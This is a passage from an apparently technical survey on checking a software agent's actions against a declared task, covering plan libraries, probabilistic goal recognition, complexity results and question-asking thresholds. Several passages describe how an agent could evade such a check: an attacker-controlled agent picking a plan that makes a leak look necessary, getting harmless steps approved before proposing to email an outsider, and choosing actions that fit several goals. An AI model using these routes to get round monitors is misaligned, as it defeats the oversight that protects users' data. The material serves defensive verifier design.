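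With 15 minutes per problem, the parser solved 266 transport problems and the planner-based recogniser solved 43. On Monroe, the planner-based recogniser solved 342 and the parser 247. These tests hid at most the last third of each plan, and the planner-based recogniser was better than the parser at handling plans with more missing. A check on an agent's first action has to work with nearly all of the plan missing. The parser also requires every method to list its steps in a fixed order, so the sales report library would have to list the three positions of open_mail separately.

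### Adding probabilities to an HTN

Höller and colleagues' recogniser returns one goal and does not say how likely it is. It also tends to prefer goals with short plans, even if the agent's behaviour would be an odd way to pursue them. Zhang and colleagues address both problems by estimating, separately for each candidate task, how likely the observed actions would be if the agent were carrying it out. They imagine the agent proceeding in three stages:

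1. The agent chooses a method for each task, with a preference for cheaper ones.
2. It puts the resulting actions in order, choosing at random from those that can run next.
3. It has completed some unknown number of them when the observer looks.

An exact calculation would have to add up every possible plan. Zhang and colleagues instead use one plan that fits the observations and one that ignores them:

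P(*O* | *G*) ≈ P(best plan containing *O*, and *O*) / P(best plan overall).

Suppose the agent has opened the drive, found the report, opened a message and attached the report, and that all methods cost the same. The chance of choosing to attach the report rather than paste it is 1/2. The chance of this order is 1/4, because the agent had two options at each of the first two steps and one after that. The chance of having completed four of the five actions is 1/6, since the agent could have completed any number from zero to five. Multiplying these gives 1/48. The most probable plan opens the mail program first, and its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Dividing 1/48 by 1/4 gives a likelihood of 1/12, or about 0.08.

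If the agent pastes the report, the likelihood is also 1/12. Ramírez and Geffner's formula penalised pasting for its cost, but here it is one of two accepted methods. The likelihood is low mostly because there are several possible stopping points and orders, so the low value is not a warning sign. A verifier that blocked every action with a likelihood below 0.5 would stop the agent immediately. The verifier should instead compare the likelihood under the declared task with the likelihood under other possible tasks, or just check that it is above zero.

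An HTN planner looks for the most efficient plan, not the most probable one, so Zhang and colleagues use the most efficient plan as a substitute. They also found that running the planner twice for every candidate task would take too long, so their program first collects up to five tasks that fit the observations and calculates probabilities only for those. A verifier would have to make sure that the declared task is among them.

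The Kitchen problems have more than 1,000 possible combinations of dishes. The table shows how often each method identified the right combination when the observer had seen every action so far.

| Share of the plan seen | Zhang and colleagues, first choice | Höller and colleagues, only answer | Zhang and colleagues, first three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% | 71.8% |
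| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.5% | 96.3% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the new method's first three choices, but the older method gives only one answer, so comparing it with the new method's first choice is fairer. By that measure, the new method is better early in a plan and worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later results partly to the test data, in which the agents always follow optimal plans, which matches the older method's assumption. The new method took 23.9 seconds per problem on average, compared with 5.1 for the older one.

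On the Monroe problems, excluding the slowest, the new method had the right goal among its first three choices 65 percent of the time when the observer had seen 10 percent of the plan. The older method was right 30 percent of the time at that point. Both reached 100 percent once the observer had seen 30 percent of the plan.

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to allow for stray actions. In one test, they took a run of an agent making spaghetti carbonara and inserted a step that adds milk to another pan. The older recogniser's explanation was that the agent was also making vanilla pudding. When they instead inserted a step that adds spaghetti to a third pan, it found no explanation. If the declared task is carbonara, a verifier should reject the pudding explanation because it assigns the milk to a different task, even though it also includes the carbonara.

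Their solution is to let the planner insert actions that no method calls for, but to assign a lower likelihood when it does. They had no planner that could do this, so they did not test it fully. In a verifier, this solution would undo the main advantage of using an HTN. The planner could insert send_to_outsider into a plan for Dana, and the likelihood would be low but above zero. The check would then need a threshold, which would have the same problems as the cost allowances in the previous section.

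### What a library adds, and what it leaves out

An action model describes what the agent can do, and a library adds how people want it done. Höller and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment that doctors know is effective, although they would find it hard to model why. A library can list the steps of the treatment without that explanation. A company could also use a library to require that an agent get approval before emailing a report, even though the email would arrive without approval.

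A library can handle several cases that the earlier tests got wrong. Sending the report to an outsider who forwards it to Dana passed even the strictest redundancy test, but a library rejects it unless someone has written that route into a method. The same is true of making the report public and then withdrawing it. Opening the report to check the month failed the redundancy test, but an author can add it to Fetch as an optional step.

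HTNs can also express rules that ordinary planning models cannot, such as a requirement that one action occur exactly as often as another. A builder could use this to make an agent close every share link it opens.

The check depends on someone writing the methods. Monroe has 46 methods for 10 kinds of goal, and users of a general-purpose agent ask for far more kinds of task than that. Even the small sales report library has gaps. If the drive is already open when the agent starts, a sensible agent goes straight to find_report, and the check blocks it because Fetch begins with open_drive. The library's author would have to add a second method for Fetch that contains only find_report.

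The check flags a legitimate action as a violation if the library lacks a method for it, and the result doesn't show whether the author forgot the method or left it out on purpose. For example, the agent might propose to share a link with Dana when no method in the library covers sharing links. The author may not have thought of links, or may have decided that they are too easy to pass on.

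## How hard the decision is to compute

Höller and colleagues' planner ran out of time on some of the Monroe problems. A faster program would solve more of them, but some of the delay comes from the problem itself. Complexity theory studies how the time or memory that a problem needs grows with the size of the input, in the worst case. Four of its terms matter for a check on an agent:

- A problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
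- A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer.
- A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.
- A problem is semi-decidable if a program can eventually confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

The hardest problems in a class are called complete for that class. A program can translate every other problem in the class into any one of them in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, but most researchers assume they do. Every known method for solving an NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem is too slow on some inputs.

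### Tests that use an action model

Checking a complete plan against an action model can be done in polynomial time. The program goes through the plan from the initial state, confirms that each action can run, applies its effects and checks whether the final state meets the goal. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, by Lin, Olz and colleagues, says that a widely used verifier called VAL exploits this. Checking the five-action plan that gets the report to Dana takes a handful of comparisons.

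Finding a plan is much harder. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This is partly because even the shortest plan can be extremely long. The sales report example has seven facts and therefore at most 2⁷ = 128 states, so its shortest plan has at most 127 actions. Fifty facts allow about 10¹⁵ states.

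A program can't store such a long plan in polynomial memory, but it can still find out whether one exists. To decide whether 128 actions are enough to get from one state to another, it tries every state as a halfway point and checks whether 64 actions are enough for each half. It splits the halves in the same way until it reaches single actions. It stores only one halfway point per level at a time, so it needs little memory, but it may take an enormous amount of time. To show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, Bylander turns each step of a computer with limited memory into an action, so that a plan exists exactly when the computation ends in a "yes". A planner that was always fast could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

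Checking an action is a slightly different problem, because it means deciding whether some plan for the declared goal contains that action. This problem is also PSPACE-complete, which can be proved with two short constructions.

- A planner can answer the check's question. Give attach_report an extra effect, "attach_report used", and add this fact to the goal. A plan for the new goal exists exactly when some plan for the old goal contains attach_report. The check's question is therefore no harder than planning.
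- A program that answers the check's question can also solve any planning problem. Add a free action called "wait" that needs nothing and changes nothing. If the problem has a plan, the agent can wait first and then follow it, so some plan contains "wait" exactly when a plan exists. The check's question is therefore no easier than planning.

Limiting the check to the next action doesn't make it easier. Any plan can start with "wait", so judging "wait" still requires determining whether a plan exists. This remains true if the action must also be useful. If "wait" adds a new fact and the goal includes that fact, every plan must include "wait", but the check still requires determining whether the original problem has a plan.

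The existence question is much easier for some action models. It is in P if actions only add facts and their preconditions only require facts to be present. The program can keep applying every available action until no new facts become true, then check whether the goal has been reached. The sales report table is such a model. If some actions can run only while a fact is absent, adding that fact too early can block them, and the problem becomes NP-complete. If actions can also remove facts, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even when no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

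The shortest-plan test is hard even in some of the easy models. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan with at most *k* actions exists is NP-complete even if every action needs just one fact and adds just one. The planner has to choose intermediate facts that help with several parts of the goal, and there may be many combinations to try. Similarly, a planner can always stack blocks into the required towers by first putting every block on the table, but finding the shortest way to build them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

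### Fitting a sequence to a library

With a plan library, even checking a complete sequence can be hard. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that deciding whether a sequence of actions solves a hierarchical task network (HTN) problem is NP-complete. The problem stays NP-complete even if the actions have no preconditions or effects, no task contains itself, the methods impose no order and the hierarchy is only two levels deep. The verifier still has to work out which methods could have produced the sequence.

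Their proof starts from the vertex-cover problem, which is known to be NP-complete. Given a graph, the problem asks whether one can choose at most *k* nodes so that every edge has a chosen node on at least one end. Take four nodes in a row, A–B–C–D, with three edges, and let *k* be 2. Choosing B and C works. The matching library has one top-level task, which breaks down into these subtasks in any order:

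| Subtask | Copies | Actions it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Edge A–B | 1 | One A or one B |
| Edge B–C | 1 | One B or one C |
| Edge C–D | 1 | One C or one D |
| Leave out | 2 | Three copies of one action, which can be A, B, C or D |
| Filler | 3 | One action of any kind |

The sequence to verify is AAABBBCCCDDD. Each "leave out" task uses all three copies of one action, so the edge tasks can use only the actions of the two remaining nodes. If A and D are left out, the edge tasks can use B, B and C, and the fillers use the remaining B and two Cs. If B and C are left out, the task for the edge between them has no action to use. The sequence therefore fits the library exactly when two nodes can cover all the edges.

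This graph has only six pairs of nodes to leave out, but a graph with 30 nodes and a cover of 15 has about 155 million combinations. There are so many because each action could belong to many different tasks. In the sales report library, every action has only one place in a task, so checking actions against the declared task involves almost no choices.

Verification can be hard even when the verifier knows the methods. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* proves that it is NP-complete even if the methods have already produced several fixed sequences of actions that the agent may interleave. This holds even with only two kinds of action. Suppose an agent edits ten files, each with its own fixed sequence of "open" and "save" steps. If the log doesn't name the files, the verifier has to work out which "open" and "save" steps belong to which file. Naming the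 file in each entry lets the verifier separate the ten sequences immediately. A builder should therefore record the object of every action as well as its type.

*Search Performance of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition in a General Model* (Banerjee and Kraemer, 2010) reports that explaining a team's actions is NP-complete even with a plan library without a hierarchy, because the recogniser must also work out which agents are working together. With one agent, the problem is in P.

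Verification is much easier if every method lists its steps in a fixed order. It is then P-complete, because the library is equivalent to a context-free grammar, the kind that ordinary parsers handle. The drawback, as with Pantůčková and Barták's parser, is that the library needs a separate method for every permitted order.

A check that runs before each action has only the start of a sequence to evaluate. Behnke and colleagues prove that, for HTNs in general, whether such a start can continue to a full solution is only semi-decidable. If the agent has done nothing yet, the question becomes whether the task has any solution at all, which earlier researchers had proved no program can always decide. A program will eventually find a legitimate continuation if one exists, but it may search forever if none does, which is when the check should block the action. The check therefore needs a time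 limit.

The general result depends on allowing tasks to contain themselves (recursion) and steps to interleave. *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) classifies the complexity of finding a solution when either or both of these features are restricted. Höller and colleagues' rewriting turns the check into this problem without adding recursion, so the same complexity classes apply to the check.

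| Where a task can contain itself | All steps in a fixed order | Flexible order |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Only through its last step | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Anywhere | EXPTIME-complete | Semi-decidable |

EXPTIME and NEXPTIME are like P and NP but allow exponential instead of polynomial time, and EXPSPACE is like PSPACE but allows exponential space. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problems that are complete for these classes. Even a library in which no task contains itself can describe very long plans. If each task breaks down into two copies of the next smaller one, 30 such methods produce about a billion actions. There would be no reason to write such methods for office tasks.

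### Counting the explanations

Recognisers such as PHATT and Yappr keep every explanation that fits the actions so far, so their running time depends on the number of explanations. Geib's *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* examines which properties of a plan library make this number large. According to Banerjee and Kraemer, the two main ones are repeated actions and unordered leaders, which are roughly actions that can begin a plan without waiting for any other step.

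Geib's *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition* gives the example of an attacker who scans a computer network. Nearly every attack begins this way, so an observer can't tell from a scan whether the attacker wants to steal data, shut down a service or route traffic through the machine. If each of ten scans could begin any of these three plans, the scans have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible explanations.

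The number can also grow because an action may belong to a plan whose other steps have not yet appeared. Suppose a plan consists of A and B in either order, then C, then D. After seeing all four actions, Geib's parser has five explanations:

- All four actions belong to one plan.
- A, B and C belong together, and D belongs to another plan.
- B and C belong together, and A and D each belong to another plan.
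- A and C belong together, and B and D each belong to another plan.
- All four actions belong to different plans.

The growth is much faster when the steps have no required order. If a task has ten different steps that can be taken in any order, and the agent may be carrying out the task several times at once, there are 115,975 ways to group the steps into plans. If one step must come first and the agent has taken it only once, all ten steps belong to the same plan.

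A verifier avoids most of this growth if its library contains only the declared task and it allows that task only once. Repeated actions can still create many possible matches. If ten subtasks can come in any order and each begins with the same "open file" action, ten such actions can be matched to the subtasks in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. As with the log of edits, naming the file in each action usually shows which subtask it belongs to.

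Better algorithms can reduce computing time. *SLIM* is considerably faster than an earlier recogniser, although its worst-case running time is still exponential. In *Emperical Evaluation of Lexicalized Plan Recognition*, Geib, Petrick and Steedman (2010) show that the time their recogniser needs for a single explanation grows only linearly with the number of actions, so most of the time is due to the number of explanations. They reduce that number by having the recogniser ignore a plan until a chosen step, the plan's "head", appears. Choosing a later head made recognition faster, except when the steps had no order. But the recogniser can't calculate a plan's probability before its head appears. If send_to_Dana were the head, the recogniser could not connect any of the earlier steps to the declared goal until that action occurred.

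*Controlling the Hypothesis Space in Probabilistic Plan Recognition* (Kabanza, 2013) limits the number of explanations and calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each goal. A check could use these bounds to stop as soon as no further explanation could change its decision.

### Restrictions that help in practice

Worst-case results describe the hardest possible inputs, which often differ greatly from the tasks people give to agents. A planner can search all 128 states of the sales report example almost instantly. A real drive and mail program contain far more facts, but most are irrelevant to the request, and a builder can leave those out of the model.

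A limit on the length of the plan also helps. Lin and colleagues show that deciding whether a solution with at most *k* actions exists is NP-complete for both action models and HTNs, if running time is measured against *k* itself rather than its number of digits. For an HTN, the limit also guarantees that the search ends. A check could, for example, require that the agent can finish within 50 more actions. This would wrongly block an agent that needs 60, so the limit should depend on the kind of task.

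NP-complete problems are often manageable because SAT solvers, which are programs for solving logical formulas, handle many large formulas well. Behnke, Höller and Biundo, in *This Is a Solution! (... but Is It though?)*, built the first plan verifier for HTNs by turning each plan and library into a formula that can be true only if the plan fits the library. The largest formula had 390 million clauses. The verifier correctly accepted the solutions and rejected the others, usually in under 100 seconds, although a few took up to 1,123. That is fast enough to check a finished plan but too slow to repeat before every click.

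Libraries with a flexible order can also be easy to check. *A Structural Complexity Analysis* finds that the difficulty depends on how many ordered sequences can run in parallel. Its results apply to tasks whose methods are already fixed, and it gives conditions for extending them to whole hierarchies. With *w* parallel sequences of *n* steps each, a verifier only has to record how far the agent has got in each one, which gives (*n* + 1)^*w* combinations. Two sequences of 20 steps have 441 combinations, but ten have about 17 trillion. The sales report task has two parallel sequences, because the agent can open a message at any point while it fetches the report.

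Steps with no ordering constraints don't add to the width, since the verifier only has to count how many of each kind are left. The paper also gives efficient methods for cases where every ordering constraint involves at least one of a few tasks. For example, an approval might have to come before 20 emails, which the agent can then send in any order.

Rules with parameters, such as "Send(file, person)", can make verification harder. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) proves that verifying a plan against a library with parameters is EXPTIME-complete, even if all the steps have a fixed order. The proof uses a task with one parameter for every cell of a computer's memory. This difficulty doesn't arise in a check on the sales report, because "Send(file, person)" has only two parameters and the user's request fills in both.

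The complexity drops to PSPACE-complete if no method is empty, meaning that no task can be done by doing nothing. Lauer and colleagues found that 11 of the 24 fixed-order domains and 8 of the 11 flexible-order domains in a 2023 planning competition had no empty methods. An author who makes checking the month an optional subtask of Fetch would probably use an empty method. Writing two versions of Fetch, with and without the check, avoids the empty method, but a task with ten independent optional steps would need 1,024 versions.

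### Asking the agent for its plan

Another way to save computation is to get information from the agent. In *Sequential plan recognition*, Gal suggests that a recogniser with too many possible explanations could ask the agent about its intentions. The software can also require the agent to supply a complete plan that begins with the proposed action and ends with the declared goal. Such a plan is a certificate, which may be hard to find but is easy to check, so the agent does the search and the software only has to check the result.

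Suppose the agent has found the report. It proposes open_mail and submits the plan open_mail, attach_report, send_to_Dana. The check uses an action model to confirm that each action can run and that Dana ends up with the report. When the agent proposes attach_report next, the check already has the rest of the plan, but any other action would require a new plan. The check should also reject plans above a certain length without processing them, since a valid plan can be exponentially long.

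The action may be right even if the plan is invalid. The agent may have left out open_mail by mistake, and a corrected plan may pass. The check should return the plan for correction before it blocks the action.

A valid plan shows only that the action can be part of a plan that reaches the goal. Emailing the outsider before Dana passes that test too, so the check should remove the proposed action and test the plan again, which takes one more pass. Useless groups of steps, such as publishing a report and then withdrawing it, are harder to find. Lin and colleagues list the general problem of shortening a plan by removing redundant actions as NP-complete. Fink and Yang's greedy method is a fast substitute.

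The agent chooses the plan, so an attacker who controls the agent can pick one that makes a harmful step look necessary, such as the plan in which the outsider forwards the report to Dana. A certificate doesn't rule out safer alternatives.

Lin and colleagues show that deciding whether a plan is the shortest is coNP-complete. For problems in coNP, a program can quickly check a proof of a "no" answer, which here is a shorter plan. No one knows of a short proof that works for every "yes". Allowing the plan to be a few steps longer than the shortest one doesn't make the problem easier. Landmarks sometimes provide a proof with little computation. Dana's goal has five landmarks and each action achieves at most one, so every plan needs at least five actions. In other problems, the shortest plan has more actions than the landmarks require, so the landmarks can't prove that it is the shortest.

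A certificate also doesn't commit the agent to anything. An agent can submit the normal plan for Dana, get approval for the first four actions and then propose send_to_outsider. The four approvals were correct because those actions were useful and harmless, but the check still has to cover the fifth.

Agents often can't write a complete plan at the start because they don't know what they will find. The drive might contain two files for March, and the right one might depend on what is inside them. The agent could submit a plan with branches, but these are harder to verify. Behnke and colleagues cite a result by Lang and Zanuttini that verifying branching plans without loops is complete for a class that contains NP and is probably larger, while allowing loops makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete. A simpler option is for the agent to submit a plan based on its best guess and replace it if the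 guess is wrong. This is safe as long as the steps it takes in the meantime are harmless, as opening a file usually is.

For a library, the agent should submit its list of actions along with the method it used for each task and the task each action belongs to, because verifying the list alone can be NP-complete. The check can then confirm every breakdown in polynomial time. The proof by Behnke and colleagues also limits the length this record needs. For a plan with five actions and a library with three tasks, it needs fewer than 20 breakdowns. The sales report needs three: "Send to Dana" into its four steps, Fetch into open_drive and find_report, and Insert into attach_report. An agent can't produce a valid record for a plan that emails the outsider.

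## When an action fits several goals

An agent trying to mail the report to an outsider can take the same first four steps as one trying to mail it to Dana. A recogniser given only those steps should return both goals, a spread of 2. A verifier has the user's stated goal, but it still needs a way to handle steps that fit both goals.

### What shared steps can reveal

Better inference doesn't help with such steps. Dividing Bayes' rule for Dana by Bayes' rule for the outsider cancels the sum over all goals and leaves

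P(Dana | *O*) / P(outsider | *O*) = [P(*O* | Dana) / P(*O* | outsider)] × [P(Dana) / P(outsider)].

If both goals lead to the same behaviour so far, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the check leaves the odds unchanged. This is why attach_report left the two goals tied at 0.47 in the planner-based test. Language models face the same limit. In one block-stacking example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, the model gave every candidate goal the same likelihood because the observed action didn't favour any of them.

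*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) expresses the limit in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. If a hundred equally likely goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching the agent reveals at most one bit, but identifying the goal takes about 6.6. In the sales report example, identifying one of three equally likely goals takes about 1.58 bits. Before the agent sends anything, its actions can show only whether it is preparing an email or deleting the report, which gives at most 0.92 bits. The other 0.67 bits are the remaining uncertainty about whether the email would go to Dana or the outsider.

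Information can also be missing because the log is incomplete. If a log lists "send message" without the recipient, the two agents' entries look the same even though the agents behave differently. Better logging fixes that, but it can't help with the first four steps, because the agents' actions don't differ there.

### Worst-case distinctiveness

In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measure how long an agent can act without revealing its goal. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), is the length of the longest sequence of actions that begins an optimal plan for each of two different goals. In their example, a passenger enters an airport and walks to either the domestic or the international gate. Both walks can begin with the same four steps, so the wcd is 4.

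The wcd of the sales report example is also 4, because optimal plans for Dana and for the outsider can share their first four actions and differ only in the last. Optimal plans for Dana and for deletion share only open_drive and find_report, but a model's wcd is the highest value for any pair of goals. Once an optimal agent has taken more than four actions, at most one goal still fits.

Listing every optimal plan would be slow, so Keren and colleagues turn the calculation into a planning problem. Two imaginary agents, one for each goal, start together and get a small discount on every action they take jointly. An optimal planner keeps them together as long as neither has to make a detour. With a discount of 0.1, the agents for Dana and the outsider take four joint actions and one separate action each, at a total cost of 10 − 0.4 = 9.6. If they also took send_to_outsider together, the total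 would be 10.5, because Dana's agent would still have to send her a copy. The planner solves one such problem for each pair of goals. On four sets of benchmark problems, the average time for the whole calculation ranged from 0.4 to 27.5 seconds, and a builder only has to run it once, before the agent starts.

The measure assumes that the agent never wastes a step, that each action's outcome is certain and that the observer sees everything. The first assumption is doubtful for a language model. If the agent may exceed the minimum cost by 1, it can email both the outsider and Dana at a total cost of 6. That run is a plan for both goals, so the observer can never tell which one the agent was pursuing. Keren's *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* extends the wcd to agents that waste steps, intentionally or not.

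*Plan Recognition Design* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) defines a counterpart for plan libraries. Worst-case plan distinctiveness (wcpd) is the longest sequence of actions that fits two different plans, even if both plans serve the same goal. In the paper's soccer example, a player defends by running and then blocking, and can attack by running and kicking. Both plans are still possible after the player runs, but the next action shows which plan the player is following, so the wcpd is 1.

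The wcpd of a library is never lower than its wcd, because plans for different goals are always different plans. In the Monroe disaster-response library, the wcd is 6 and the wcpd is 10, partly because a plan to supply electricity may or may not include a drive to fetch fuel for the generator. In the sales report library, both values are 4. A verifier needs the wcpd only if the user would accept some ways of doing the task but not others.

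### Redesigning the tools

A builder can also change the environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner, an approach called goal recognition design. In the airport, a single barrier lowers the wcd from 4 to 0 without making either walk longer. Keren and colleagues search for such changes by removing actions from the model and rejecting any removal that makes a goal harder to reach. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, their faster method found an improvement in 9 to 47 percent of problems, depending on the domain. Mirsky and colleagues remove rules from plan libraries in the same way. Removing one rule halved both measures in a soccer library, but removing up to four rules reduced neither in Monroe.

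The method finds no action to remove in the sales report example either, because removing any action from an optimal plan makes some goal harder or impossible to reach. It rules out such removals to protect every goal, since passengers for both gates have a right to catch their flights. But a check has to protect only the declared goal, so for this task the builder can remove send_to_outsider and delete_report.

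Another option is to change how the tools work. Suppose the agent has to name a recipient when it opens a message, and the message can go only to that person. The two email goals then share only open_drive and find_report, so the wcd falls to 2. If the mail tool also can't open a message once the drive is open, every plan to email the report has to begin by naming the recipient, and the wcd is 0. Each goal takes as many steps as before, but the agent can no longer look at the file first, which it might need to do if the report lists who should receive it.

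Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, drop the assumption that agents behave optimally. They train a neural network to predict the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) from an environment and a model of the agent's behaviour, which can be another network trained on human actions. In their experiments with people, the redesigned environments made goals easier to recognise. A builder could try the same with a software agent's logs. For environments where the observer can't see every action, *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* proposes adding sensors. The equivalent for a software agent would be to log each command inside a script that otherwise appears as one action.

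*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) also covers the opposite aim, goal privacy, which keeps goals indistinguishable for longer. An agent that knows its actions are being checked could likewise prefer actions that fit several goals.

### Setting the threshold by what errors cost

If the tools can't be changed, the check can allow the steps that the goals share and be strict about the action that distinguishes them. In the sales report example, it would compare the recipient with the request when the agent tries to send the report. This is safe only if the shared steps are harmless. Putting the report in a public folder could be a step towards either sharing it with Dana or leaking it, and it is harmful in both cases.

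When doubt remains at the separating action, the check needs a threshold, which should depend on the loss from each error. Suppose the address book contains two people called Dana, a colleague and a client. The agent is writing to the colleague, and the check estimates a 0.1 probability that the user meant the client. In whatever unit the builder chooses, the loss is 100 for sending the report to the wrong Dana, 2 for blocking a legitimate action, 1 for asking the user, and 0.5 for discarding a draft with the wrong attachment. If the user always answers correctly, the expected losses are as follows.

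| Proposed action | Allow | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| attach_report | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Send to the colleague | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 1 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

The check should allow the attachment but ask before sending the email, even though the probability of an error is the same for both. For the email, allowing has the lowest expected loss only if that probability is below 1 percent. If the check can't ask, it should block the email when the probability is above 2 / (2 + 100), or about 2 percent.

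*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to agents that must decide whether to act or ask. It defines the value of a question as the expected utility of the best decision after the answer, minus that of the best decision now. The agent asks if this value exceeds the loss from asking. Before the email, the best decision without asking is to block, with a loss of 1.8. A correct answer reduces that loss to 0, so the question is worth 1.8. The agent should ask, because the loss from asking is only 1.

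They compared this rule with several others, including one in which the model asks a question whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, whereas the confidence threshold needed tuning for each task and each penalty for asking a question.

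This calculation must use the probability that the action is wrong, which can differ from the probability that the agent has the wrong goal. An email to the outsider leaks the report even if the agent meant to help Dana.

### Where the prior probabilities come from

The figure of 0.1 for the client could come from past emails. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, point out that nearly all recognisers simply assume that every goal is equally likely. They estimate the priors from earlier runs instead:

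P(*G*) = (*k* + *C*_G) / (*kn* + *C*),

where *C*_G is the number of runs in which the recogniser correctly identified goal *G*, *C* is the total of these counts for all goals, and *n* is the number of goals. The constant *k* keeps any prior from being 0, which no later evidence could raise. If the user meant the colleague in 180 earlier requests and the client in 20, then with *k* = 1 the client's prior is 21/202, or about 0.10.

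Priors help most when there is little other evidence. In one test, the agents pursued a favourite goal half the time. In block-stacking problems, learned priors raised the recogniser's accuracy from 22 to 44 percent when it had seen 10 percent of the actions, but lowered it from 100 to 66 percent when it had seen all of them. The prior for the favourite goal had probably outweighed actions that should have been enough to identify the goal. In the other three domains, the priors improved early recognition without reducing accuracy later.

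Estimating a prior for an attack is harder because successful attacks may be rare in the logs, and an average over all runs can mislead. Suppose an attacker controls the agent in one run in 1,000 overall, but in one in 20 of the runs where the agent has read a web page with instructions to send files. If a leak counts as a loss of 100, the risk of an attack adds 0.1 to the expected loss from sending an ambiguous email in an average run, and 5 after the agent has read such a page. The check should use different priors depending on what the agent has read.

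### Choosing a question for the user

In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues look at how to choose questions when a recogniser has many explanations for the same actions. In logs of students using a virtual chemistry lab, seven actions had more than 11,000 possible explanations on average. The method asks whether a particular plan is part of what the student is doing, and picks the plan for which the answer should leave the least uncertainty:

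P(yes) × *H*(explanations left after yes) + P(no) × *H*(explanations left after no).

Here *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. After a "yes", the method also keeps unfinished plans that could still become the confirmed one.

Narrowing down the possible explanations took about 18 questions per log, compared with 28 when the questions were chosen at random. Even 18 would be far too many for someone who wants to send an email. In a second, simulated domain, about 30 percent of the explanations remained after every useful question had been asked, so asking can't always remove the ambiguity.

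The question that removes the most uncertainty may not be the most useful one. Suppose it is also unclear whether the user wants the draft or the final version of the report, and both are equally likely. Asking about the version removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while asking which Dana removes only 0.47. But if sending the wrong version causes a loss of 5, the expected loss from the doubt about the version is 2.5, compared with 10 from the doubt about the recipient. The question about the recipient should therefore come first.

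Language models are not yet good at telling which missing facts would change the plan. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks in which another person or program held facts the model needed. Some facts changed the best plan, such as one vehicle having to return by 10:00. Others sounded just as important but changed nothing. The models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that models tend to ask generic, safe questions unless they are rewarded for reducing uncertainty. A specific question, such as "Did you mean Dana in sales or Dana at the client?", is more useful than a generic one, such as "Shall I go ahead?"

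People's answers are also less reliable than assumed in the table of costs. When a model in the study by Tang and colleagues proposed a wrong plan, people left out the correcting fact in 43 percent of replies, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary simulated user. A check tested only on simulated users could therefore look better than it is. If users approve a fraction *e* of the emails addressed to the wrong Dana, asking costs 1 + 0.1 × *e* × 100, which exceeds the 1.8 cost of blocking once *e* is above 8 percent.

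Software can ask the user some questions before the agent starts. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) describes a planner that looks for subgoals the user may have left unstated and works out an optimal number of questions to ask about them. The paper tests the method on standard planning problems but not with users.

### Why behaviour can't settle the goal

Even a complete record of what an agent does in every situation would not show what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which studies how a machine might learn human preferences. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which scores what it does, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some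 planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify an agent's goal. An agent that wants Dana to have the report and chooses well behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and always chooses badly. The second explanation is hardly more complicated, because it only reverses both parts of the first. The explanation that the agent wants nothing and just happens to act this way is among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions, and that observation alone can't supply them.

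Recognisers that compare plan costs assume that agents usually avoid unnecessary costs. Without this assumption, send_to_outsider could come from a competent agent that wants the outsider to have the report, or from a confused one that wants Dana to have it but mixes up the addresses.

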